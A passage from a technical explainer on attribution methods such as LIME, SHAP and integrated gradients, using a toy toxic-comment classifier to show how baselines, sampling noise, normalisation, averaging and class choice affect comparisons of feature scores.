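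However, RevealCancel's scores fell into tiers. Shrikumar and colleagues link the tiers to repeated motifs. When a sequence contained several TAL1 motifs, those motifs shared the credit for TAL1's presence, so an equally strong match could score lower just because the sequence contained other copies. The label depended only on whether the motif was present, so the lower score doesn't mean the sequence contained weaker evidence.

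### LIME's neighbourhood

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how LIME creates the altered copies of a text that it fits its linear model to. For a text with d distinct words, LIME picks a number s from 1 to d uniformly at random, then deletes s of those words, also at random. It deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, so ten uses of "idiot" share one score, while "idiot" and "moron" get separate scores.

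The average copy of a 100-word comment, with no repeated words, loses 50.5% of its words, and the average copy of a four-word comment loses 62.5%. LIME then weights each copy by

weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

where ν, the bandwidth, determines how quickly the weight falls. At the default of 0.25, a copy that has lost a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has 0.02.

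The insult's score in each comment therefore describes its effect in fragments of that comment. The fragments can change the score in a network where words interact, but not in a plain sum. Half-deleted comments may also be unlike anything in the network's training data.

The bandwidth also affects scores. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. An auditor should at least use the same value for every comment and check that the comparison holds at other values.

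### Sampling error

LIME and most Shapley software also produce different scores on each run because they use random samples. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes the usual Shapley algorithm for text. Each draw picks a random order of the words and a random text from the data, which supplies the words not yet added. A word's score is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over many draws.

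With the average baseline, 80% of draws give the insult a score of 3 because the random comment contains no insult, and the other 20% give it 0. The standard deviation is 1.2, so the average of 100 draws has a standard error of 0.12. If the auditor scores A and B with separate draws, the difference has a standard error of 0.17. Both true scores are 2.4, but the estimates could easily differ by 0.3 through noise alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.1 at the 95% confidence level, the auditor would need about 2,300 draws per comment.

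Using the same random comments for A and B takes less computation. Both scores then contain the same error, which cancels completely when the classifier is a plain sum and at least partly for many other classifiers.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this noise in classifiers of tabular data. They ran SHAP five times on the same model and input, drawing a new sample of 100 background rows each time. For a neural network trained on a large set of credit records, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the top-ranked feature kept its rank in about 96–97% of runs.

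On the credit records, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest that confident predictions can have small scores that are close together, so slight noise changes their order. Explaining probabilities, as they did, may have made this worse because saturation shrinks the scores of confident predictions. Scores may also be less stable for inputs unlike the training data, as earlier work cited in *RoSHAP* (2026) found.

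Repeated runs can show whether a difference exceeds the noise:

1. Run the method 20 times on both comments, with a new random sample each time but the same sample for both comments.
2. Subtract B's score from A's in each run.
3. Calculate the average difference and a 95% interval around it, which is the average ± 2.09 × standard deviation / √20.

Suppose the differences average 0.30. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.49, so noise is an unlikely explanation. With a standard deviation of 0.9, it runs from −0.12 to 0.72, and the auditor can't tell which score is higher. More draws per run usually narrow the interval. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) repeated a Shapley estimate 150 times at each of several sample sizes and found that the estimates varied less when more orders were sampled.

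Fixing the random seed, as tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* does for shuffled DNA baselines, makes a result reproducible but doesn't reduce its error. Stable results can also be misleading. Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the background data by a few cluster centres made scores vary much less between runs, but on the credit records the top three features often differed from those obtained with the full background data. An interval measures only random error, so it can't show that two comments have different baselines.

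### When the network really uses a word differently

Some differences remain after the auditor has fixed the baseline, grouped repeated words and reduced the noise, because the network itself treats the same word differently in different contexts. Suppose engineers retrain the toxic-comment classifier, and it now adds another 1 to the log-odds when a comment contains both an insult and a threat. With the empty comment as the baseline, the insult still scores 3 in A. In B, Shapley values and integrated gradients split the extra 1 equally between the insult and the threat, so the insult scores 3.5. Deleting the insult lowers the log-odds by 3 in A and by 4 in B, which confirms that the difference comes from the classifier.

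Similar scores across inputs can also be wrong, as the DNA experiment shows. When the network has to detect both motifs together, a TAL1 motif should score higher if the sequence also contains GATA1, but guided backpropagation gave it similar scores with and without GATA1.

In some classifiers, a word contributes less to the output when the text is longer. Mardaoui and Garreau studied linear models that use TF-IDF, which weights each word by its frequency and rarity and then scales the document's vector to length 1. If a text has d distinct words that each occur once and are equally rare, each word has a value of 1/√d, so the same word contributes half as much in a text of 100 words as in one of 25. LIME's score for a word is roughly proportional to its contribution in these models, so it correctly halves too.

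The auditor can distinguish this dilution from credit sharing by deleting the word. Deleting a diluted insult still lowers the log-odds, though by less than in a short comment. If "idiot" and "moron" share credit, deleting either one changes nothing, and deleting both lowers the log-odds by the full 3. Credit sharing is a kind of context dependence, since the second insult has no effect once the first is there. Whether the two comments count as equal depends on whether the auditor is comparing single words or all the insults in each comment.

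## Normalising, averaging and directly comparing the scores of two inputs

Attribution software often rescales each input's scores before drawing the map, so that small scores are as easy to see as large ones. Analysts also turn scores into ranks or average them over many inputs. Each of these steps discards information, sometimes information needed to compare two comments. To learn why two comments got different outputs, the auditor can instead use one comment as the baseline for the other.

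### Dividing by a comment's own scores

Suppose the toxic-comment classifier has a fourth feature, the word "silly", which adds 0.1 to the log-odds. A comment containing only "silly" has a probability of 0.130, barely above the empty comment's 0.119. But if the software divides each comment's scores by that comment's largest absolute score, "silly" gets 1.0 and appears in the same deep red as the insult in comment A.

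The table shows how common scalings change the score of each comment's strongest feature, using log-odds and the empty comment as the baseline. The root mean square is the square root of the average squared score across all four features.

| Scaling | Insult in A | Insult in B | Insult in C | "Silly" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Divided by largest absolute score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
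| Divided by sum of absolute scores | 100% | 60% | 67% | 100% |
| Divided by root mean square | 2 | 1.66 | 1.79 | 2 |

All these scalings preserve the signs of the scores and the ratios between features of the same comment, but they change the size of the scores, which therefore no longer add up to the change in the log-odds. The percentages correctly show how much of each comment's evidence came from the insult. But A's author, who sees 100% beside B's 60%, would wrongly conclude that the same insult changed the log-odds more in A than in B.

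Dividing by the signed total can be worse. If a threat in a comment scores 2 and "thanks" scores −1.5, the total is 0.5, so the threat gets 400% and "thanks" gets −300%.

Recent studies often discard the signs as well. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for tabular data, divides absolute scores by their sum for every method it tests. In comment C, this would give "thanks" a 33% share, as if it were evidence of toxicity.

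In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers. They took the absolute values of the scores, then rescaled each map so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1. This suited their aim of comparing how each method distributes its scores across the image, because the methods' scores have very different ranges.

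The same procedure would be misleading for comments. If comment B's map covers only the words in the comment, the insult gets 1 and the threat gets 0, although the threat adds 2 to the log-odds. Keeping the signs doesn't help, because the stretching moves the zero point. In comment C, scores of 3 for the insult, 0 for the absent threat and −1.5 for "thanks" become 1, 0.33 and 0.

### The noise in a maximum

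Dividing by the largest score may also add noise. One test compares a network's attribution maps before and after some of its parameters are replaced with random values, and the original version divided each map by its largest absolute score. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that this division makes the comparison noisier.

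Their argument treats a map's scores as n draws from a distribution. If q is the value that a fraction p of draws fall below, the variance of its estimate is approximately

p(1 − p) / (n × f(q)²)

where f(q) is the density of scores at q. (The paper's version omits the square.) Extreme values are rare, so f(q) is tiny there and the estimate is noisy. The maximum also tends to grow with the number of draws. For a normal distribution, the largest of 10 draws averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,000 averages 3.2. Dividing by the maximum can therefore make the words of a long comment look weaker than those of a short one.

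An error in the largest score also changes all the other normalised scores. If sampling error raises the insult's score in comment B from 3 to 3.3, the threat's normalised score falls from 0.67 to 0.61, even though its own estimate hasn't changed.

Binder and colleagues divide by the root mean square instead, which uses every score in the map. They don't subtract the mean first, because a score of 0 means no contribution and the mean has no such interpretation. They accept dividing by the maximum for display, where the colours need a bounded range, but treat comparison as a separate goal. Their scaling helps when comparing the patterns of two maps, but not when the auditor wants to compare the insult's weight, since it gives the insult 2 in A and 1.66 in B.

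### Scaling features or scaling inputs

An auditor with scores for many comments can put them in a table with one row per comment and one column per feature. Moradi (2025), in *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI*, uses such a table to find groups of features that act together, and describes two ways to scale it:

- Column scaling divides each feature's scores by a measure of their overall size across all inputs.
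- Row scaling divides each input's scores by the sum of their absolute values, so that inputs with unusually large scores don't dominate the results.

Column scaling divides the insult's score by the same number in every comment, so an insult that counts twice as much in one comment as in another still scores twice as much. But it can make a weak feature look as important as a strong one. Row scaling preserves comparisons between features within a comment but not between comments.

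For display, the auditor can avoid both problems by dividing every score by the same constant, or by fixing the colour scale at, say, −5 to 5 for all comments. The map for "silly" would then correctly appear almost white.

### Ranks

Row scaling divides all of a comment's scores by one positive number, which doesn't change their ranks. The ranks show which feature mattered most within a comment, so the auditor can use them to check whether the insult was the main factor in both A and B.

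Ranks can't show that the insult mattered equally in both comments. The insult ranks first in A, B and C, but "silly" also ranks first in its own comment, with a score of 0.1. A word's rank can also change when its score doesn't. If a comment contained both the insult and a slur with a score of 4, the insult would rank second with the same score of 3.

The auditor should also state whether the ranks use signed or absolute scores. In comment C, "thanks" ranks second by absolute score and last by signed score.

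### Averaging over many inputs

Average scores describe how a classifier behaves over a set of comments, but positive and negative scores can cancel. For example, when scores are measured from the site's average comment, an insult scores 2.4 if present and −0.6 if absent. The table assumes that insults, threats and "thanks" occur independently, in 20%, 5% and 30% of comments.

| Feature | Signed mean, flagged comments | Signed mean, other comments | Signed mean, all comments | Mean absolute score, all comments |
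|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 2.40 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.96 |
| "Thanks" | 0.42 | −0.07 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Threat | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.19 |

Over all comments, every signed mean is exactly 0, because each score measures a difference from the average and these differences cancel. Averaging flagged comments separately from the rest prevents this, but the signed means still need careful reading. For example, "thanks" has a positive mean among flagged comments because few of them contain the word, although its presence lowers the log-odds.

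Absolute means don't cancel, but they mix a feature's weight with how often it occurs. For a feature that is either present or absent in a plain sum, the mean absolute score is

2 × share present × share absent × absolute weight

"Thanks" therefore ranks above the threat, although a threat changes the log-odds more. The ranking shows which features account for differences between comments on this site, and the order could reverse on a site with more threats.

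Using the empty comment as the baseline avoids the cancellation here, because an insult then never scores below 0 and its signed mean is 0.6. Cancellation can still occur if a feature's effect changes direction. Suppose "killed" adds 2 to the log-odds in threats and subtracts 2 in praise such as "you killed it on stage". If both uses are equally common, the word's signed mean is 0 and its mean absolute score is 2.

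*φ-Table* (2025) proves that a feature can have a positive mean absolute SHAP value but no linear trend in either direction. One example is a feature that raises the output equally at both ends of its range.

Mean absolute scores are common in current work. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) averages absolute SHAP values over its test set for three kinds of classifier, then combines the results into one ranking of features. This ranking can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

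Analysts also use the mean absolute score to decide which features to remove from a model. A score of 0 on a single input is not enough to justify removing a feature. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the example of cos(2πx1) + sin(2πx2), where x1 scores 0 at x1 = 1/4 but affects the output elsewhere. The paper recommends checking the variance of a feature's scores over the data.

Even a score of 0 on every real input doesn't always show that the classifier ignores a feature. On the site where people write in capitals exactly when they insult someone, suppose the classifier adds 1 to the log-odds if a comment has capitals or an insult but not both. No real comment triggers this rule. With baselines drawn from real comments, capitals score 0 in every real comment, because the effects of adding them before and after the insult cancel. Yet the classifier would add 1 to the log-odds for a harmless comment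 in capitals.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) fixes this by shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the scores. The shuffled data would include comments with capitals but no insult, where capitals get a nonzero score. The paper proves that a feature is safe to discard if its average score over such data is small.

### Signed averages in a real network

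In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared averaged scores with those of single inputs. They used a sparse autoencoder to convert the internal activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into 32,768 features, most of which are inactive for any given text. They then trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on these features to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

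Within each classifier, every attribution method explained the same output, so two methods couldn't disagree simply because they were explaining different quantities.

For the regression, they averaged each feature's signed SHAP value over 2,000 sentences, with 100 other sentences as the baseline. They also calculated each feature's sign consistency, the share of sentences where its score has its more common sign. Sign consistency helps reveal when a signed mean combines opposing scores, but it also depends on the baseline. In the toxic-comment classifier with the average baseline, the insult's sign consistency is 80% and its more common sign is negative, because 80% of comments lack an insult.

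They then tested the scores on 100 sentences by setting one feature at a time to zero in GPT-2 and measuring how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the average rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects, counting only features active in the sentence.

| Classifier and test | Sentence's own SHAP scores | Averaged SHAP scores |
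|---|---|---|
| Regression, direction of effect | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Network, direction of effect | 0.09 | −0.44 |
| Regression, size of effect | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Network, size of effect | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The averages did worse on direction. They did better on size for the network, but the difference for the regression could be due to chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging loses information about direction.

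This is to be expected for the regression, because a feature's signed mean equals its weight times the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 sentences and in the 100 baseline sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same data, so the true difference is zero and the sign of the mean depends largely on sampling error. The regression's weights don't have this problem. In another test, which increased each of 116 features instead of removing it, the weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect, compared with −0.05 for averaged SHAP scores.

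Even the scores for single sentences correlated only weakly with the effects. This doesn't necessarily mean that the scores explain the classifiers badly, because the experiment measured effects on GPT-2's next word, while the scores explain separate classifiers trained on its activations.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also calculated rank correlations only over features with nonzero scores, because with thousands of zeros included, the correlations would mostly measure agreement about which features to ignore. The same precaution applies to comparing two comments' rankings.

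### Using one input as the baseline for the other

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that different baselines suit different questions. If the auditor wants to know why comment B got a higher probability than comment A, the natural baseline is A, and the scores then add up to f(B) − f(A).

*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) presents a method for banks that need to explain why two runs of a forecasting system gave different results. It uses the first run's inputs as the baseline for the second, and divides the difference in results among the input changes with Shapley values or integrated gradients.

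A more familiar approach is to explain A and B separately from the empty comment and subtract the scores. On the probability scale, the two procedures give different answers:

| Feature | Direct comparison, with A as the baseline | B's Shapley values minus A's, with the empty comment as the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0 | −0.080 |
| Threat | 0.222 | 0.301 |
| Total (before rounding) | 0.222 | 0.222 |

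Both comments contain the same insult, so it can't explain why their probabilities differ, and the direct comparison gives it a score of 0. Subtracting the two comments' scores gives it −0.080 because of saturation, which makes the insult and the threat together raise the probability by 0.159 less than the sum of their separate effects. B's Shapley values split this shortfall equally, which lowers the insult's score by 0.080. In the direct comparison, the insult is already present when the threat is added, so the whole shortfall comes out of the threat's score.

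A feature can also get a score for being absent. If comment C is the baseline for B, the log-odds rise by 3.5, of which the threat contributes 2 and the missing "thanks" 1.5. On the probability scale, Shapley values give the threat 0.331 and the missing "thanks" 0.244, while integrated gradients give them 0.329 and 0.246.

Swapping the two comments should only reverse the signs of the scores, as it does for both of these methods. Gradient times input fails this test, even when it multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two inputs. For the threat's effect on the probability, it gives 0.090 from A to B and −0.393 from B to A, because it uses the sigmoid's slope at only one end. The actual change is 0.222 in either direction.

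### When subtraction gives the same answer

The two procedures agree if the output is additive, meaning that it is a constant plus one term for each feature:

f(x) = c + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gn(xn)

Let r be any baseline. Changing feature i from its value in r to its value in x changes the output by gi(xi) − gi(ri), whatever values the other features have. This change is the same for every order of adding features, so it is the feature's Shapley value. Integrated gradients gives the same result when the terms are differentiable, because the derivative with respect to feature i depends only on that feature's value.

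Subtracting A's score from B's then gives

(gi(Bi) − gi(ri)) − (gi(Ai) − gi(ri)) = gi(Bi) − gi(Ai)

The baseline's term cancels, and the right-hand side is the score of feature i in B when A is the baseline. The proof also works for a baseline made of many inputs, because their average term cancels too. It doesn't cover conditional Shapley values, where a feature's score can reflect information it carries about other features.

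In log-odds, the toxic-comment classifier is additive, so both procedures give 2 to the threat and 0 to the insult. The procedures can still disagree in log-odds if the features interact before the output. The retrained version, which adds another 1 when a comment contains both an insult and a threat, has log-odds of 1 for A and 4 for B. The direct comparison gives the whole difference of 3 to the threat, while subtraction gives 2.5 to the threat and 0.5 to the insult.

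The direct comparison shows that B's extra toxicity comes from adding a threat. Subtracting the scores shows that the insult also contributes more in B, which is what A's author wants to know. A direct comparison cannot show this, because it always gives a score of 0 to a feature with the same value in both comments.

This guaranteed zero can also bias tests of attribution methods. Xie and Al-Moubayed edited 100 pairs of sentences by adding or removing a sentiment word, and checked whether the scores for the edited sentence identified the changed features. They avoided using the original sentence as the baseline, because the scores would then depend directly on the changes and the test would be too easy.

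With an ordinary baseline, SHAP distinguished changed features from others fairly well when the change added a word, with an area under the curve of 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the change removed a word, the area was 0.52. An attribution map of one sentence may therefore show little about what the sentence lacks, so an auditor who wants to know what is missing has a good reason to compare two inputs directly.

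### Pairwise Shapley Values

Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, developed direct comparison into a general method called Pairwise Shapley Values. They worked on it at the property company Zillow, and took the idea from the way estate agents price a home, which is to find a similar home that sold recently and adjust its price for the differences. The method has three steps:

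1. Choose a reference for the input. It can be random, the closest input by a standard measure such as Euclidean distance, or one that meets rules from the field. For homes, such rules might require a similar location, size, condition and sale date.
2. Create hybrids that take some feature values from the input and the rest from the reference, and run the model on them.
3. Estimate the Shapley values from the hybrids' outputs with KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted linear model to them.

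Features with equal values in the two inputs score 0, so the calculation could skip them. For comments A and B, this would reduce the number of possible hybrids from eight to two. Xu and colleagues didn't implement this shortcut.

They tested the method on home prices, the electrical properties of polymers, and the classification of compounds by whether they inhibit HIV. The home data cover more than 560,000 sales in King County, Washington. A random forest trained on sales from January 2020 to October 2023 predicted prices in December 2023 with a median error of 10.6%.

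In one example, two ordinary Shapley methods assigned −$97,000 and −$316,000 to the size of a 1,360-square-foot home, but neither showed what size it was measured against. The pairwise explanation was easier to interpret, estimating that having 430 square feet less than a comparable home lowered the price by $27,000, while traffic noise two units lower raised it by $38,000.

Xu and colleagues also tested direct comparison against subtraction. For ordinary methods, they took 500 random pairs of homes, subtracted one home's score for size from the other's, and divided by the difference in square feet. For the pairwise method, they divided the direct score by the same difference.

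| Method | Mean, dollars per square foot | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features set to 0 | 95 | 250 |
| Absent features drawn from the data | 172 | 239 |
| Conditional Shapley | 234 | 244 |
| Pairwise, random reference | 191 | 135 |
| Pairwise, closest reference | 189 | 139 |
| Pairwise, comparable home | 189 | 139 |

The pairwise results vary much less, even with random references. In an additive model with exact scores, subtraction and direct comparison would give the same result, so the difference in spread probably comes from interactions in the random forest and sampling error. A smaller spread doesn't prove that the pairwise values are more accurate, because nobody knows the true value of a square foot in this model.

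The three ways of choosing a reference gave such similar means that the choice had little effect on this measure. Xu and colleagues report no significant differences between the three, which is inconsistent with their p-values below 0.001 for both comparisons with random references.

The pairwise method also assigned the whole change in price to size when the experimenters changed only a home's size, but its definition guarantees this when nothing else differs. It is faster than the version that draws absent features from the data, taking 0.08 seconds per explanation instead of 1.83. Setting absent features to zero also takes 0.08 seconds, so the speed comes from using a single baseline.

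The choice of reference still matters for individual explanations. A reference similar to the input makes unrealistic hybrids less likely, and in the home data, scores more often had the expected direction when the two homes were more alike. But an unusual input may have no good match. Xu and colleagues' method also gives no estimate of uncertainty, and they warn that the scores reflect correlations the model has learned, which may not be causes.

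The evidence for binary classifiers is limited because only the HIV task involves classification, and all the detailed comparisons above use home prices. Xu and colleagues suggest extending the method to text by using a comment with a similar meaning as the reference, but they didn't test this. It would require a way to match the features of the two texts. The toxic-comment classifier uses the same short list of features for every comment, so these can be matched directly. But when the features are individual words, the third word of one real comment has no natural counterpart in another.

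## When the scores for the two classes are exact negatives

When an auditor maps comment C for both classes and the maps explain the two probabilities, the second map is usually the first with every sign reversed, so it adds no new information.

### Proof of the sign reversal

Write a(f) for the score that a method gives one feature when the target output is f. The input, the baseline and all other settings stay fixed. Suppose the method has two properties:

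- It is linear in the output, so a(αf + βg) = α × a(f) + β × a(g) for any numbers α and β.
- It gives the feature a score of 0 if the output is a constant.

Since p0 = 1 − p1,

a(p0) = a(1) − a(p1) = −a(p1)

For log-odds, the first property is enough, because log(p0/p1) = −log(p1/p0). Both results hold for single-output and two-output classifiers. They do not hold for the two separate logits of a two-output classifier, because the sum of those logits can vary between inputs.

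The table shows both reversals for comment C, with the empty comment as the baseline. The scores in the probability rows are Shapley values and add up, apart from rounding.

| Target output | Empty comment | Insult | "Thanks" | Comment C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of toxic | −2 | 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Log-odds of harmless | 2 | −3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of toxic | 0.119 | 0.480 | −0.222 | 0.378 |
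| Probability of harmless | 0.881 | −0.480 | 0.222 | 0.622 |

Gradient times input has both properties, because derivatives are linear and the derivative of a constant is 0. Integrated gradients averages derivatives, which preserves both. Shapley values also have both, because they average differences in the output, and averaging is linear and any constant cancels in a difference. This holds under all three of Sundararajan and Najmi's rules for absent features, since each rule only averages outputs. If a method applies different rules to positive and negative contributions, its scores for the two classes may not be exact negatives.

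### Ridge regression in LIME

LIME needs a separate check because it gets its scores by fitting a model. It uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. For each altered copy of the comment, let y be the probability of toxic and let z record which words remain. LIME chooses an intercept b and coefficients w that minimise

sum over copies of weight × (y − b − w·z)² + λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

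where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To explain "harmless", LIME replaces y with 1 − y. Take any b and w, and try 1 − b and −w in the new problem. The error on each copy is

(1 − y) − (1 − b) + w·z = −(y − b − w·z)

Squaring the error removes its minus sign, and −w has the same penalty as w. Any candidate for "toxic" with coefficients w and intercept b therefore fits as well as the candidate for "harmless" with coefficients −w and intercept 1 − b. The best solutions for the two classes are related in the same way, so their coefficients are exact negatives and their intercepts add up to 1.

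The proof requires the penalty to exclude the intercept, because b² and (1 − b)² usually differ. The formula in Mardaoui and Garreau includes the intercept in the penalty. But TensorWatch's copy of LIME's fitting code, `explain_instance_with_data()`, uses scikit-learn's regression, which doesn't penalise the intercept.

The code sets the penalty λ to 1, as the version for tables does. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that this penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero. It shrinks both classes' coefficients equally, so they remain exact negatives. The shrinkage is slight for text because, as Mardaoui and Garreau point out, LIME fits 5,000 copies by default and most comments have at most a few dozen distinct words.

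The two classes must also share the same copies, weights and selected features. LIME often keeps only some of the words and selects them separately for each class, but its default procedures choose words by how much they improve the fit or by the absolute size of their coefficients, and both criteria select the same words for either class.

According to LIME's documentation, a single call uses the same perturbed copies of the input for every requested class, but by default it explains only class 1. An auditor who makes a second call for class 0 will usually get a new random sample, so the scores will be only roughly opposite.

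### SHAP's paired scores for a random forest

Politecnico di Torino's *Lab 3*, a university exercise from April 2026, shows the reversal in real output. It trains a random forest on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then runs SHAP on the forest's probabilities. For the first person in the data, the largest scores are:

| | Class 0: $50,000 or less | Class 1: more than $50,000 |
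|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.725 | 0.275 |
| Relationship | 0.105 | −0.105 |
| Marital status | 0.082 | −0.082 |
| Education | −0.040 | 0.040 |
| Capital gain | 0.036 | −0.036 |
| Eight other features | 0.072 | −0.072 |
| Probability | 0.980 | 0.020 |

The base values are the forest's average probabilities over the background data, so they add up to 1. The unrounded scores match to seven decimal places.

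The lab then runs SHAP again on the same person. Education now scores −0.028 for class 0 instead of −0.040, and country of origin changes from slightly positive to slightly negative. The total is still 0.255, because SHAP's estimates satisfy completeness in both runs, but each run samples different random orders of features and so divides the total differently. The class 0 scores from one run and the class 1 scores from the other would therefore not be exact negatives.

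### Selecting the wrong class or scale

The lab's charts show scores for class 0, so a reader who expects scores for the positive class could easily misread them. For example, the forest predicts that one of the people plotted earns more than $50,000, so the bars pointing right for that person count against the prediction. The chart titles name the class, but a chart copied into a report may lose its title.

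Code written for older versions of SHAP can also select the wrong scores. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) record that version 0.45.0 (March 2024) changed the format for models with several outputs. Earlier versions returned a list with one array per class, so `shap_values[1]` meant the scores for class 1. Newer versions return a single array indexed by input, feature and class, so `shap_values[1]` means both classes' scores for the second input, and the scores for class 1 are `shap_values[:, :, 1]`. The old expression often causes an error because the shapes no longer match, but code that only averages the scores may run and return the wrong result.

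The scale depends on the model as well. SHAP's documentation for its tree explainer gives these defaults for binary classifiers:

| Model | Scores returned | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn random forest | one set per class | probability |
| XGBoost or LightGBM | one set | log-odds |

An analyst who replaces a random forest with XGBoost therefore gets a different scale and a different array shape, even with the same SHAP settings. The change in scale has confused users, because log-odds can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In 2018, a GitHub user asked why an XGBoost classifier trained on the same census data had base and output values outside that range (asstergi (2018), in *Output value in binary classification task is outside [0, 1] range*).

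You can catch both mistakes by adding the base value and all the scores for one input, then comparing the sum with the classifier's probability for the class. In the lab, 0.725 + 0.255 = 0.980 matches the forest's probability for class 0. If the scores are in log-odds, you need to apply the sigmoid to the sum before comparing. The check works best on a confident prediction, since a probability near 0.5 is almost the same for both classes.

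### Why the second map adds nothing

"Thanks" scores −1.5 for "toxic" in comment C, so the classifier already treats the word as evidence for "harmless". The "harmless" map repeats this score as +1.5. If the auditor reports that the "toxic" map identified the insult as the main evidence of toxicity and that the "harmless" map confirmed it, the auditor is counting one calculation twice.

Any error in one map also appears in the other with the opposite sign, so agreement between the maps doesn't show that either is accurate. In the lab's first run, education scored −0.040 for class 0 and 0.040 for the other class. The second run gave −0.028 for class 0, so at least one of the runs was off by about 0.006 or more. Rerunning the method with new random samples, or deleting the feature and rerunning the classifier, would test the scores.

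The comparison is still useful for testing the software. If a method with both properties gives maps of p1 and p0 that aren't exact negatives, the two calculations must have differed in some setting, such as the baseline or the random sample.

A second map can also show something new if the software leaves negative scores out of the first. By default, LIME's image tool shows only the regions that support the chosen class. Turning on the negative regions gives the same information without a second map.

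### Opposing effects that cancel

Neither map shows a feature's influence when its effects cancel to give a score of 0. Suppose the classifier also responds to "sorry", which adds 1 to the log-odds by itself, perhaps because sarcastic comments often use it, but subtracts 1 when the comment contains an insult. In a comment with both, "sorry" has a Shapley value of 0, the average of +1 and −1. Integrated gradients also gives it 0, and with either method its score on the "harmless" map is 0 too. Yet deleting "sorry" would raise the log-odds from 0 to 1, and the site would flag the comment.

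*CAFE* (Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by tracking positive and negative influence separately through the network. In one example, a network outputs 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. When both inputs are 1, each pushes one hidden unit up and another down, and the pushes cancel. Gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give both inputs a score of 0. CAFE can give each input a positive score of 1 and a negative score of 1.

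CAFE has a setting that controls how much of the cancelled influence it includes. At the highest setting, the scores can reflect the effect a feature might have had without the others, which may be far larger than its actual effect. In another of the paper's examples, an input gets a positive score of 49.16 although the network's output barely changes.

A second map of the log-odds would be redundant even with CAFE, because under CAFE's rule for linear layers, reversing the sign of the output swaps each feature's positive and negative scores.

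### The exception for log-probabilities

The reversal fails for log-probabilities, because log p0 = log(1 − p1), which isn't a linear function of log p1. With z as the log-odds again, the slope of p1 is p1 × p0 and the slope of p0 is −p1 × p0. Dividing each slope by its own probability gives

d(log p1)/dz = p0

d(log p0)/dz = −p1

By the chain rule, a feature's gradient is its log-odds gradient multiplied by p0 on the "toxic" map and by −p1 on the "harmless" map. The signs are opposite, but the magnitude on the "harmless" map is p1/p0 times that on the "toxic" map.

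For comment B, p1/p0 is exp(3), or about 20. Gradient times input gives the insult a score of 0.14 for "toxic" and −2.86 for "harmless". Choosing "toxic" and rejecting "harmless" are the same decision, but a reader could conclude from these scores that the insult counted strongly against "harmless" and hardly at all for "toxic". The "toxic" scores are tiny because log p1 is already close to its maximum of 0, while log p0 can fall without limit. For comment C, where p0 is larger than p1, the "toxic" map is the stronger one.

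Complete methods show a much smaller imbalance, because they measure the whole change from the baseline. The table gives the insult's scores in comment B, with the empty comment as the baseline for the last two methods.

| Method | Log-probability of toxic | Log-probability of harmless | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.142 | −2.858 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.247 | −1.753 | 3 |
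| Shapley values | 1.229 | −1.771 | 3 |

The last column is always the log-odds score, since log p1 − log p0 = log(p1/p0). An auditor who has only the two log-probability maps can therefore subtract one from the other to get a single map of the decision.

SHAP's tree explainer can also explain a model's log loss, and the same asymmetry makes the size of those scores depend on the correct label as well as on the classifier. For a binary classifier, log loss is minus the log-probability of the correct label. The insult's Shapley value in comment B would be −1.23 if the correct label is toxic and 1.77 if it is harmless.

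### Shapley compositions

Another approach is to explain both probabilities at once. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, treat the list of class probabilities as one object, called a composition, in which only the ratios between entries matter. They replace ordinary arithmetic with two operations:

- To add two compositions, multiply their matching entries and rescale the results to sum to 1.
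- To multiply a composition by a number, raise each entry to that power and rescale.

A feature's Shapley composition is its Shapley value calculated with these operations, so it is also a list of positive numbers that sum to 1. A feature with no effect gets equal entries. For comment C, with the empty comment as the baseline, the calculation is:

| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Empty comment | 0.119 | 0.881 |
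| Insult | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| "Thanks" | 0.182 | 0.818 |
| Product of the three rows | 0.0207 | 0.0342 |
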